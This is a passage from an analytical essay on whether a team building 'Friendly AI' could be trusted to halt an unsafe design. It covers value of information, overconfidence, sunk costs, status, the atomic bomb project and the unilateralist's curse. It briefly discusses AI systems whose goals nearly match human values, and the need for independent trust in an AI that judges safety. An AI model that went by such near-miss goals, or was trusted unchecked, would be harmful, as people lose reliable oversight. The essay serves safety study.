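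Cryptographers learn that a definition is wrong when somebody breaks a scheme that satisfies it. AI systems may be able to speed up the same process for definitions of safety, by searching for designs that meet a proposed definition and still do something terrible. This could give a team in a few months some of the experience that Wei Dai thought would take decades. But people have to recognise the terrible results, and some will be too complicated for them to judge unaided. If they ask an AI to judge for them, they need a separate reason to trust that AI.

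## The argument for studying the design before deciding

### Dai's estimate and the answer to it

Wei Dai questioned the sanity of a Friendly AI team in May 2012. In an earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, he had guessed that people of present-day intelligence had a low chance of building a Friendly AI, even with unlimited money. He thought they had a high chance of building an Unfriendly one by accident or of helping somebody else to build one. He reasoned partly that building a Friendly AI must require some minimum level of intelligence. Humans seemed only just intelligent enough to build an Unfriendly superintelligence, and he would have found it surprising if the minimum for a Friendly one were the same.

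One reader objected that invention depends on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, since the same species invented windmills and, much later, space shuttles. Dai answered that he was thinking of the next hundred years at most. He also called his view a feeling, and doubted that anyone could improve much on gut instinct. People could study the history of AI and philosophy, or practise correcting their known biases, but he did not think this would close the wide gaps between their intuitions.

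The estimate has very little behind it. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Dai took up the argument that it therefore has a reasonable chance of being wrong, and that people should study Yudkowsky's design and other approaches before going ahead or giving up. Dai understood this to be the standard view at the Singularity Institute, "except possibly for Eliezer", and wondered why nobody had made this argument to him earlier. He later added that Carl Shulman had given him a version of it.

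In a comment that Dai quoted in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, Shulman said that one of the main reasons for organising a small team was the ability to drop a design that nobody could show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". Dai had charted how the chances of a Friendly AI, an Unfriendly AI and no AI at all might vary with a team's ability. Shulman thought that a team able to stop would shift much of the probability from Unfriendly AI to no AI. But he described the ability to stop as a separate target in choosing the team, and did not think anyone could guarantee it.

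For the argument to work, the pessimistic estimate has to be uncertain enough for new evidence to overturn it. Serious study has to be able to produce that evidence before somebody else builds an AGI. People then have to act on the team's finding, so that a team that finds the design unsafe stops. Finally, the information has to be valuable enough to justify the resources the study uses and any danger it creates.

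Dai himself said the estimate is uncertain, and it is also hard to be confident that people would act on the finding. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a 2013 discussion, someone answering for MIRI defined success as "actually constructing an FAI" and thought it would be very dangerous to run the organisation on any other model. Under that definition, even a well-founded decision to stop would count as a failure. Muehlhauser was more reassuring. He did not think even Yudkowsky was confident enough in himself to make a serious attempt despite mounting evidence that it would end badly.

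### What information is worth

The value of information is how much learning it before a decision improves the expected outcome. Information has value in this sense only if some possible finding would change the decision. A weather forecast has no such value to someone who will carry an umbrella regardless.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good, who had introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion two years earlier, proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

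The proof is short. Suppose that action A is the agent's best choice if it has to choose now. If it looks at some evidence first, it can still choose A after any finding, or it can switch to an action that has come to look better. After every possible finding, then, its best choice is at least as good as A. Now average over all the findings, giving each its probability. The average for A is exactly what A was worth before the agent looked, because an ideal agent's present estimate already equals the average of the estimates it might hold later. In symbols, with e for a finding, a for an action and U for utility:

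Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is the expected utility of looking before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The value of the information is the difference between them. It is positive whenever some possible finding would make another action better than A.

Good's result holds if the information is free, the agent updates its beliefs correctly, and the agent controls its own later choice. Information is not free in this sense if looking at it takes money or time the agent needs, or helps a rival. The result is about averages. A true piece of evidence can mislead even an ideal agent, but the agent cannot expect evidence to mislead it on balance.

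To apply this to a Friendly AI with invented numbers, suppose the design has a 0.2 probability of being workable. Building it gains 100 points if it is workable and loses 50 if it isn't, and giving up scores 0. Building now has an expected score of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20, so an agent that has to decide now gives up and scores 0. If a free study could first reveal for certain whether the design is workable, the agent would build in the 20% of cases where it is and give up in the rest, for an expected score of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = +20.

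The study is therefore worth 20 points. It beats building now by 40, but that comparison flatters it, since nobody who believed these numbers would build now. The value depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Chance that the design is workable | Building now | Perfect free study first | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −47 | +2 | 2 |
| 20% | −20 | +20 | 20 |
| 33⅓% | 0 | +33 | 33 |
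| 60% | +40 | +60 | 20 |
| 90% | +85 | +90 | 5 |

A study is worth most to someone who is evenly torn between building and giving up, and little to someone who is nearly sure either way. Telling a pessimist that the estimate might be wrong therefore doesn't justify a study by itself, because the study's value depends on how likely the estimate is to be wrong. Suppose a disaster caused by somebody else is also a loss of 50 points. A study worth 20 points stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of such a disaster by 40 percentage points. If the chance of a workable design is 2%, a rise of 4 percentage points is enough to cancel the study's value.

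For anyone who currently favours giving up, the study can help only by finding that the design is safe, since a finding that it is unsafe would not change their decision. Safety is probably harder to establish than danger. One clear flaw can show that a design is unsafe, but a team that finds no flaw may have missed one, especially if the design depends on philosophical answers that nobody knows how to check. Dai worries that a team would solve such problems wrongly while believing it had solved them. That mistake could produce a false finding of safety, which is the finding that would change a pessimist's decision.

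The example treats giving up as safe, which is also debatable. If other people are likely to build an Unfriendly AI anyway, a failed attempt at a Friendly one adds less harm. In a passage that Dai quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in a "relatively small region of possibility." Dai disagreed about how small it was. If building an Unfriendly AI is about as hard as finding a way to raise human intelligence, and building a Friendly AI is much harder than either, then trying to build a Friendly AI does harm, because it draws people and money away from raising intelligence and makes an Unfriendly AI more likely to come first.

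The feasibility assessment was meant to continue throughout the research rather than end in a single verdict. When a reader asked whether the people who assessed feasibility had to be the ones who would build the AI, Dai said he had pictured one research team that would keep reassessing both feasibility and safety. He had called it a feasibility team only to stress its most important job at the start. Such a team has to decide repeatedly whether to proceed, each time with more of its own work at stake.

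### Putting off the decision

Vladimir Nesov argued that research should continue because people would know more later. He thought they should defer the decision about building as long as they could do so without too much harm. He could not rule out that somebody would find a definition of human preferences simple enough for a team to use before whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He thought research on decision theory could test that possibility, since it might lead to a workable definition or show why the hope was naive. If it showed the hope was naive, people could use the result to persuade whoever was powerful enough to win a race to emulation.

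Recalling an earlier estimate, Nesov put the chance that nobody would ever build a Friendly AI at about 95% if people did the research before emulation arrived, and about 97% if they did not. He accepted that research might raise the risk of an Unfriendly AI within any given number of years, but he cared about the chance of eventually building a Friendly AI, and thought the same research could improve it.

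By his estimates, research would raise the chance of eventual success from 3% to 5%. That is a large proportional improvement, but both figures are guesses, and a small error in either would cancel it. Another participant opposed accepting fairly predictable losses soon for unpredictable gains in the distant future, and wanted all the research to stop until its supporters agreed with Dai. That demand would have given every doubter a veto, but the complaint about prediction is fair, because the harm Nesov conceded was nearer and easier to foresee than the benefit he hoped for.

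Dai also cared about the chance of eventual success, but he thought Nesov had left out other ways to achieve it, such as raising human intelligence first or having careful people win the race to emulation. If research on Friendly AI brought an Unfriendly one closer, there would be less time for any of them. Nesov replied that he saw only a tiny chance of success after emulation too, because the risk of an Unfriendly AI would keep growing, and anyone using emulation to build one quickly would probably beat anyone using it to be careful. If he was right, it made little sense to sacrifice the present attempt for a later one.

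They also disagreed about when deferring would become too dangerous. Nesov thought a closed project should eventually replace openly published work, but he described the current state of the theory as "nil" and thought it was too early for that. Dai pointed out that this assumed there would be a closed project. People might well decide never to build a Friendly AI without first raising human intelligence, in which case the open work might be preparing for something that should not happen. He also thought the right time to stop depended mainly on how many people had taken up the research and how much influence the Institute still had over them, so the research could already be hard to stop while the theory was at an early stage.

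Nesov's principle is sound, since building a superhuman AI is about as irreversible as a decision can be. But people can put off that decision either by studying the design or by leaving it alone, and either way they can still build later unless a rival finishes first. The principle alone is therefore no reason to prefer study, which is the better choice only if the knowledge gained is worth more than the added danger.

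### What technical work could teach

Muehlhauser gave the most specific account of what the extra knowledge would be. He had moved from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013, and in a conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he said he expected to get certain strategic insights only by doing Friendly AI research. His example concerned what others called almost-Friendly AI, an AI whose goals come close to human values but miss in a way that could be worse than indifference. Such an AI might keep people alive but ignore their suffering. Muehlhauser wanted to know how many of these designs lie close to the Friendly ones, and how much more work a team that can already build an AGI needs to get past the terrible designs to a good one, which he did not expect to learn "from a philosopher's chair".

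These questions affect whether to build. The invented example assigns a loss of 50 points to a failed attempt, which is far too small if most near misses are worse than an indifferent AI destroying humanity. A team would then need a much better chance of success before an attempt made sense. Muehlhauser said the key question was how much an attempt at Friendly AI raised the chance of an almost-Friendly one, and how much of that extra risk people were willing to accept. He expected work toward Friendly AI to clarify this more than any other research he could think of.

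He gave Dai a longer list in 2013, in the discussion under *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* He wanted to know what kinds of researchers the work needed, how hard it was mathematically and philosophically, and how subtle it became when people really tried to make progress. If it was less subtle than Yudkowsky expected, which he thought possible, a company such as Google could do most of it. He also asked which parts the Institute could hand to outsiders, and which problems had hidden dangers that made secrecy wise.

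Muehlhauser supported his claim with comparisons from other fields. The founders of a risky business should do some analysis, but eventually they have to start making the product, because they will learn things from making it that they couldn't learn from earlier analysis. Philosophers who comment on a science often do worse than scientists in the field who can think at a high level about it. People who consider molecular nanotechnology from a distance may fear "grey goo", a mass of runaway self-copying machines, above everything else, but those who work through the physics find that it is probably easier to avoid than some of the technology's other dangers. He thought tool AI was similar, an idea that looks attractive until somebody considers in detail how to build it.

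The comparisons make it plausible that detailed work corrects ideas formed from a distance, but they are a worse guide to the dangers of that work. A business that learns from a failed product loses its investors' money, and the physics of grey goo can be worked out on paper. The most awkward question on Muehlhauser's list is the one about hidden dangers. If a team can discover that a problem is dangerous only by working on it, the team may already have the dangerous result, or have published part of it, by the time it finds out.

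The list also mixes two kinds of information. The difficulty of the problem could change a decision about whether to build. Information about which kinds of researchers the project needs and which work it can outsource is mostly useful for running the project better once someone has decided to continue.

Dai asked what strategic information the Institute's workshops had produced so far. "Very little so far," Muehlhauser answered, adding that they had not been doing it for long. Dai said that, in that case, the work seemed to use a lot of resources and risk a lot of harm for so little information. He thought even early technical work on Friendly AI might help people build AGI sooner, leaving less time for every other way of reducing the danger.

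Muehlhauser replied that any new strategic insight by then took a lot of work, because Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few others had found most of the easy ones over the previous 15 years. Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence had taken many person-years to write, and Muehlhauser wasn't sure it contained anything new to insiders. Mathematical research at least attracted extremely able people more easily than strategy research did, and academics took it more seriously. Muehlhauser was trying to interest some of these people in strategy by inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book.

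Dai said he found it fairly easy to write down strategic ideas that readers valued. Muehlhauser had the impression that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already thought of most of them. He said people in MIRI's strategy meetings quickly reached arguments that some there had known for more than five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. Dai asked whether this wasn't crazy, since reasoning kept in two or three people's heads could not help anyone else. He also doubted that it was a good guide even for MIRI, because no outsider could check it. Muehlhauser agreed, saying Dai was "preaching to the choir". He had tried many ways to get the arguments written down, including paying people to interview the experts and write up notes, but most had failed.

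Dai had the stronger argument about what to do next. MIRI had not published relevant arguments that outsiders could have criticised at almost no risk. That does not refute Muehlhauser's claim that some facts come only from technical work. Nobody could have learned from Shulman's notes, however complete, how close the worst designs lie to the good ones. But it is sensible to start with information that takes little work and risk to get, and the difficulty of getting busy people to write is a weak reason to start with something more dangerous.

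Muehlhauser's own expectations also weakened the study-first argument as a case for MIRI's work. He thought the chance that a nonprofit would build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI was "pretty slim". If MIRI was unlikely to build one whatever it found, learning whether it should would be of little use. He therefore offered another reason for the work, suggesting that an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would surely be better than one with 40. Dai wasn't sure, because the extra effort might turn an indifferent AI into an almost-Friendly one. Muehlhauser agreed that this was possible and deserved more analysis. But this was the question he hoped technical work would answer, and nobody could say in advance that the work would be harmless in the meantime.

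### What Dai's objection denies

Dai's objection concerns the people who carry out the study. Good's theorem is about a single ideal agent whose aims don't change when it looks at the evidence. A research team has several members, whose beliefs, ambitions and loyalties may change as they work.

If a team's members are overconfident about their abilities, they don't update correctly, and studying the design may fail to correct their original estimate or may make it worse. In Good's proof, an ideal agent's present estimate equals the average of its possible later estimates, so the agent can never expect to become more optimistic. If an outsider can predict that a team will become more confident in its design the longer it works on it, whatever the evidence, then the team's later confidence is a poor reason to build it.

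A team might also read the evidence correctly and still refuse to act on it, because its members have spent years on the theory or have come to see themselves as the people who will build a Friendly AI. In terms of the proof, the agent then fails to choose the best action after each finding. In the invented example, a team that builds regardless of what it finds scores −20, which is worse than if nobody had studied the design. Dai had become concerned that research on decision theory might be dangerous, but admitted that he was having trouble getting even himself to stop.

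The leaders of a team may sincerely decide to give up, but they cannot make that decision for a colleague who leaves to start a rival project. Whatever that colleague takes along adds to the risk of studying the design, as does anything that leaks while the team is still together.

The reason for studying the design first was that people could not yet judge whether building it was safe. But they would have to judge the team before the study began, and in 2012 they knew very little about how to do that either.

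## Overconfidence, sunk costs and identity inside the team

Three of the dangers Dai named come from the team's own judgment. An overconfident team believes its design is safer than it is. A team swayed by sunk costs may know the danger and continue anyway, because stopping would waste years of work. People attached to their role may continue because they would lose their standing or sense of identity if they stopped.

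The easiest way to tell overconfidence, sunk costs and identity apart is to ask what would make the team stop. Overconfident people would stop if they knew the right probability. People swayed by sunk costs might continue even then, though newcomers with the same knowledge would stop. People attached to their role would stop if they could move to equally respected work. Sunk costs and identity can also begin at different times. A team has no sunk costs on its first day, but some of its members may have thought of themselves as future builders of Friendly AI for years.

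Most of the experiments used students or online survey respondents. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but they are a poor guide to how strongly it would affect a few hand-picked mathematicians. In the discussion of *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, one reader pointed out that nobody had a good account of what makes one person "more sane" than another, and doubted that studies of the general population would provide one.

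### Overconfidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Overconfidence here means giving good outcomes higher probabilities than a well-calibrated forecaster would. A team can be overconfident about its design simply because it overestimates itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design has a 20% chance of being safe, and the team searches for a fatal flaw and finds none. If the team believes it would have caught such a flaw 95% of the time, it should now put the chance of safety at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83%. But if it would really have caught only 40% of fatal flaws, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 29%. If a safe design gains 100 points and an unsafe one loses 50, building is worthwhile only when the chance of safety is above one in three, so the overconfident team builds when it should have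 given up.

Everyone in this example reported their results honestly and applied Bayes' rule correctly. Their only mistake was overestimating their ability to find flaws. Checking again can make this error worse. If the team treats a second search as independent of the first, its confidence rises to 99%, but the right figure is still 29% if the same people miss the same flaws both times.

The closest evidence comes from scientists who forecast how their own projects would turn out. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 of them sent forecasts. Before the results were known, each investigator gave the probability that the trial would produce a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, recruit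 as many patients as planned and finish collecting its main data on time.

| Outcome | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result for the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The investigators did no better than that on whether the treatment would succeed, and much worse on recruitment and timing. They tended to give higher forecasts to treatments that went on to succeed than to those that failed, but their probabilities were too high overall.

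Only about one investigator in six replied, and the trials with known treatment results were larger and at a later stage than a sample of trials whose investigators had not replied. A drug trial is also very different from an untested theory of superhuman AI. But the investigators were experienced, and they were forecasting a familiar kind of project with many past trials to compare it with. A Friendly AI team would have no such past projects. The investigators' smallest average error was 16 percentage points. In the invented example, an error that size would make a 25% chance of safety look like 41%, so building would seem to gain on average when it actually loses.

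Scientists can also be too hopeful about other people's work. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes experts' forecasts about repeating published cancer experiments. Of their predictions about statistical significance, 73% favoured success, which proved far too optimistic. The experts were more doubtful that the repeated experiments would find effects of the original size. A reviewer with no stake in a Friendly AI design may therefore share its designers' optimism if everyone in the field has learned to trust the same kind of argument.

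Recruitment can add to a team's overconfidence even if no individual is biased. Suppose 100 equally able people estimate the chance that the design can work. The right answer is 20%, and their estimates scatter evenly around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the ten most hopeful people join the team, their average estimate will be about 38%. Their errors don't cancel out because the people who underestimated the chance stayed away. If the members then consult mostly each other, their agreement will seem to confirm the estimate.

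In practice the selection would probably be stronger. People who think Friendly AI is hopeless seldom apply to work on it, and an organisation that wants determined staff has little reason to recruit them. An outsider also could not rely on a team's caution as a sign of good judgment because, as one of Dai's readers noted, many people obsessed with the safety of food, medicines or air travel are not sane about it.

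Yudkowsky gave a more personal explanation in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought AGI researchers could vividly imagine reading that a rival had beaten them, or running out of investors' money, but the possibility that their own mistake would kill everyone did not seem as real to them. He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, but he had once argued like them. People who think this way may acknowledge the danger and still give it almost no weight in their decisions.

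### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that somebody has already spent and cannot get back. It should not affect their next decision, which should depend only on future costs and benefits.

A feasibility study normally produces sunk costs. To find out whether a design is safe, the team may have to develop a theory of self-modifying agents, a new decision theory and a way to specify human wishes. Suppose that after ten years one part of the design fails its test. Giving up would make much of the theory useless, so the team spends another two years on a repair and has even more to lose when the next part fails. Eventually the team builds the design to make use of a theory it developed only to judge whether the design was safe. Unlike an overconfident team, it may know that the design has only a 25% chance of being safe.

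Past work can be a good reason to continue a project because it leaves less to do. A company that has dug nine-tenths of a tunnel only has to pay for the last tenth, and a team with most of a theory is closer to building an AI than a team with none. But the greatest possible harm from building a Friendly AI is the disaster if it goes wrong, and that harm is still ahead however much of the theory the team has finished.

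The standard experiments are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), which asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor brought out a plane that was faster and much cheaper to run. Asked whether to spend the last 10% of the money, 41 of 48 students said yes. Other students read that, after the competitor's plane came out, an employee suggested using the company's last $1 million to start the same kind of project. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

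In a separate experiment with the same stories, students who imagined having already spent the money also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41% on average, compared with 34% among students who imagined having spent nothing. So sunk costs can produce overconfidence, though Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or the decision to continue led them to raise the estimate. This matters for a Friendly AI team because a member who feels the pull of past work may experience it as a sincere belief that the design is safe.

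Arkes and Blumer also tested real behaviour by randomly charging buyers of season tickets at a university theatre either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, and each of the discount groups used about 3.3. The effect lasted for months, but there was no significant difference over the last five plays of the season. The experiment included only 54 people.

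Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions is weaker evidence for the sunk cost effect than it seems. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that both trips turned out to be on the same weekend. Just over half (33 out of 61) chose Michigan. But other students imagined winning a free trip to one of the same destinations, and 44 out of 86 also chose the more expensive one. Arkes and Blumer were testing whether the effect weakens when people have not spent their own money, and they drew no firm conclusion. Many students may have chosen Michigan for reasons unrelated to sunk costs.

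They used the ski question again to test whether training helps. About a third of economics students chose the more expensive trip, even though they had studied sunk costs that semester and their own professor handed out the questionnaire. Psychology students did about the same, whether or not they had studied any economics. Learning about the mistake did not seem to help students avoid it. That is discouraging for a plan to train a team this way, though the question's other weakness applies here too.

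In 1976 Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, ran an experiment with 240 students. Some chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million, while others were told that a financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw how the divisions had done over the next five years and divided a further $20 million between them. Students gave more to the original division if they had chosen it themselves, and also if it had done badly. Those who had chosen a division that did badly gave it the most.

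Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated this with 400 people online. On average, participants gave the original division these amounts out of $20 million:

| Who had made the first choice | Division had done well | Division had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.49 million | $8.41 million |
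| Somebody else | $9.02 million | $6.99 million |

People again favoured a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones, the opposite of Staw's result, and responsibility had no special effect after a failure. People who had chosen badly mostly moved the money elsewhere, but moved less of it than people who had inherited the choice. In another experiment, Dhanda and colleagues gave 568 people a story about a bet on when a bus would arrive, and failed to reproduce an earlier finding that personal responsibility makes people persist.

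Other later work has also found a smaller sunk-cost effect, but has not ruled it out. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 estimates from earlier studies and found an effect whose size depends on the kind of decision. They distinguished using something one has already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from putting more into an unfinished project. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three of Arkes's later studies with 659 people. They found smaller effects in two and no support for the third.

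A team of theorists mainly invests time and thought, for which the evidence of sunk-cost effects is weakest. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, tested 821 people because an earlier researcher had found that lost time had less influence than lost money, and they again found a difference between the two. On mental effort, Bogdanov et al. (2026) note that a series of attempts to reproduce an apparent sunk-cost effect failed. They add that earlier studies of effort had looked only at whether people use something they already have. A research team instead has to decide whether to keep working towards something it doesn't yet have.

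*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* is a sceptical review of the subject that gives two reasons for persisting with a project. Someone who always moves to the most promising new project may never finish anything, because new projects look better than they are. Past spending may also indicate how close a project is to success. These are good reasons when people can survive their failures and learn from them, but a Friendly AI team could not count on doing so after switching on the machine.

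The same review suggests that the worst cases in large organisations have other causes. The British government privately regarded the supersonic airliner Concorde as a commercial disaster, but at each stage some politicians and officials found it in their interest to continue. On this evidence, sunk costs are a real but fairly modest danger for people who only think about a design. They may stick with it more because of their careers and reputations than because of the hours they have spent on it.

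### Identity and status

If a team decides that its design is unsafe and that nobody should continue the work, its members are no longer the people who will build a Friendly AI. They may lose their jobs, the attention of donors, the respect of colleagues who shared their hopes, and their sense of purpose. The prospect of these losses can influence even someone who joined last month and has almost nothing invested in the theory.

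A team can build an AGI it has never found safe without anyone deliberately ignoring the evidence. The team has to decide which flaws are fatal and when it has studied them enough. Calling a flaw fatal ends the project, while calling it an open problem lets everyone keep an interesting job. A team that reassesses safety as it goes can therefore postpone a verdict for years. If a rival then comes close to building an AGI, the team, with an almost finished design and a strong belief that it is more careful than anyone else, may build despite its list of open problems.

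Dai tried to protect himself from this kind of influence. In another discussion on LessWrong, he said that he had privately given the Institute various kinds of help, and preferred to think of it as helping people he knew and liked. Although he had no salary or position at the Institute to lose, he was afraid that taking on the role or identity of a supporter would make him less objective about the whole subject. He suggested that Shulman, who had joined the staff, might be more confident in his own rationality.

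In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he also concluded that he could not trust any of the critics of Friendly AI, himself included, and did not think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better at reasoning their way to the right answer. To avoid offending the other critics, he left readers to supply the unflattering explanations for their positions. A critic known for saying that a project should stop also has a reputation to protect, so critics' conclusions need as much checking as builders'.

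Choosing people who don't care about being Friendly AI researchers is the obvious response, but one reader of Dai's post replied that this conflicts with choosing people who understand the subject deeply. Few people learn such a difficult subject without years of work, and most who do that work care a lot about it. The Institute's hiring plans made the conflict worse, because the highly committed people it wanted probably have the most to lose from a decision to stop.

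Another reader thought weaknesses involving status might be the worst of all. A researcher's worst lapses may matter more than their average good sense. A reader gave the example of someone who is perfectly rational 99% of the time but has occasional fits of rage, and who might be more dangerous than a steadier colleague who reasons slightly less well. The team will probably decide whether to build at a tense moment, with a rival close behind and everyone's reputation at stake, so how people reason when they are calm is limited evidence of how they will reason then.

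Yudkowsky made the unusually honest observation that admitting an error can still protect a person's sense of importance. When he realised in 2002 what his early AI proposals would have done, he decided not to say that he had almost destroyed the world. He thought that would be "too prideful", because it would confirm how much he mattered when he needed to accept how far he had fallen short. But he could abandon those proposals and still be a designer of AI, now with a harder problem to solve. Concluding that nobody should attempt the design would have meant giving up that role as well.

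No experiment has tested whether people will give up a role like this one. Staw's experiment comes closest, because all the students faced the same $10 million of past spending and only some had chosen where it went, which separates the wish to defend a decision from the wish not to waste money. But a student who plays a financial officer for part of an hour has very little of their identity at stake, so the small effects in later studies don't show that the wish to defend a decision would be weak in a real team.

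### The scientists who stayed on the atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb had joined because they feared Germany would build one first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The scientists tested their bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

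Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. People usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. By his own account, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they did not have to respond to his example.

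Forty years later, Rotblat described why he thought the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and they put off any debate until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the work should have stopped but feared harming their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to leave the decision to others.

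The fear for careers fits Dai's concern about roles and status, and people who wait to see the test of something they spent two years building may partly be defending that effort. Dai does not list curiosity, though it may be the motive that would most strongly influence the brilliant mathematicians the Institute wanted. Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a simpler reason for staying in a 1981 television interview. He had joined because of the German threat, and he thought he had gone wrong by not reconsidering why he was there when Germany was defeated.

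A few people did raise the question. The physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss the bomb's effect on civilisation, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded those present to carry on. Wilson later wished he had left when Germany surrendered. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after the surrender.

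The comparison with a Friendly AI team fails in several ways. The United States was still at war with Japan, so a scientist could stay for reasons unrelated to career or wasted effort. The scientists also had no authority to end the project, and one person's departure made little difference to it, whereas Dai was concerned with a team that could decide for itself whether to stop. And the news from Germany was about a rival, and did not show that the American bomb was likely to fail or to kill the people who built it. Scientists might have reacted very differently to strong evidence that the test would destroy the world. Some of them had considered that possibility and rejected it after calculating that a nuclear explosion could not set the atmosphere on fire.

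The case still shows how easily a team can forget its purpose. Able people joined an emergency project for one stated reason, and almost all of them kept working when that reason disappeared. A Friendly AI team that justifies its work by saying somebody worse will otherwise build an AI would be in a similar position if the rival slowed down.

### Being wrong without being biased

A commenter on Dai's post asked how the risks of irrationality compare with the risk of making the best possible effort and "just plain being wrong". This is a serious objection to spending so much attention on the team's character. If the problem is as hard as Dai thought, even a perfectly honest and modest team could make a fatal mistake because of something nobody yet understands.

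In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it took part in reactions that greatly increased the explosion. We don't need to assume that the designers were attached to their roles to explain the wrong prediction, because this omission is enough.

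Another reader answered that bias and ignorance are connected. People who lack information can recognise that they don't know enough, or overconfidence can keep them from recognising it. The distinction is useful for a team that can still stop. Of the designs that a well-calibrated team calls 90% safe, one in ten will be disastrous, but the team knows the size of that risk and can decide whether to accept it, while an overconfident team accepts a much larger risk without knowing it.

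The objection is right that a flaw in the design would most likely come from something the team didn't know. Better experiments might have revealed the behaviour of lithium-7, but picking calmer people would not have. Whether the team builds despite the flaw depends much more on its judgment, including how much it allows for things it hasn't thought of. That allowance is very hard to get right when nobody has built the machine before, so a team could misjudge it badly even if its members had no personal stake in the answer.

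Muehlhauser thought Dai's worries came mainly from a fear of "mission lock-in", in which inertia and the discomfort of admitting a mistake keep an organisation on its course. He answered that even Yudkowsky would not press on against mounting evidence. Muehlhauser worked with Yudkowsky and knew him well, and Yudkowsky had already abandoned one plan when he came to think it was deadly.

This is a fair answer to the worry about sunk costs and, to some extent, the worry about attachment to a role, since both involve people who resist evidence they can see. It does much less to address overconfidence. In the example, the team searches for flaws and finds none, so evidence against the design never accumulates. Each failed search makes the team more confident, as does each philosophical answer that looks right to all its members.

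Dai replied that he was less confident in Yudkowsky's rationality than Muehlhauser was, but that he worried more about the other people MIRI was getting interested in these problems than about Yudkowsky's own attempts. He asked how MIRI would get them all to stop.

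## Splits, recruitment and the spread of dangerous knowledge

Muehlhauser did not answer that question in the discussion. He wrote "Ok, gotcha" and arranged for Dai to talk it over with him and Yudkowsky a few days later. The question is hard even if nobody on the team is overconfident or attached to the work. Suppose the team studies a design, judges correctly that it is too dangerous to build, and gives up. Its members still know what they learned, and anyone can read what they published. The team doesn't control what other people, or even some of its own members, do with that knowledge.

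### A member who rejects the verdict

Dai feared that members who rejected a decision to give up would leave and start their own AGI teams. These teams would be well ahead of any other new rival because they would already know the theory and which approaches had failed. They would probably also be less careful than the original team, since the members most likely to leave are those least convinced of the danger.

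Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse the general problem of a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but can each take some action without the others' consent. Each member will act if they estimate that the action's value is positive, so the action happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it, whatever the rest think. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

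Suppose the action would really do harm, so that its true value V is negative. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error. A person wrongly favours the action if their error is larger than −V, which is enough to make a harmful action look beneficial. Call the probability of this p. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n people judge correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is:

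1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

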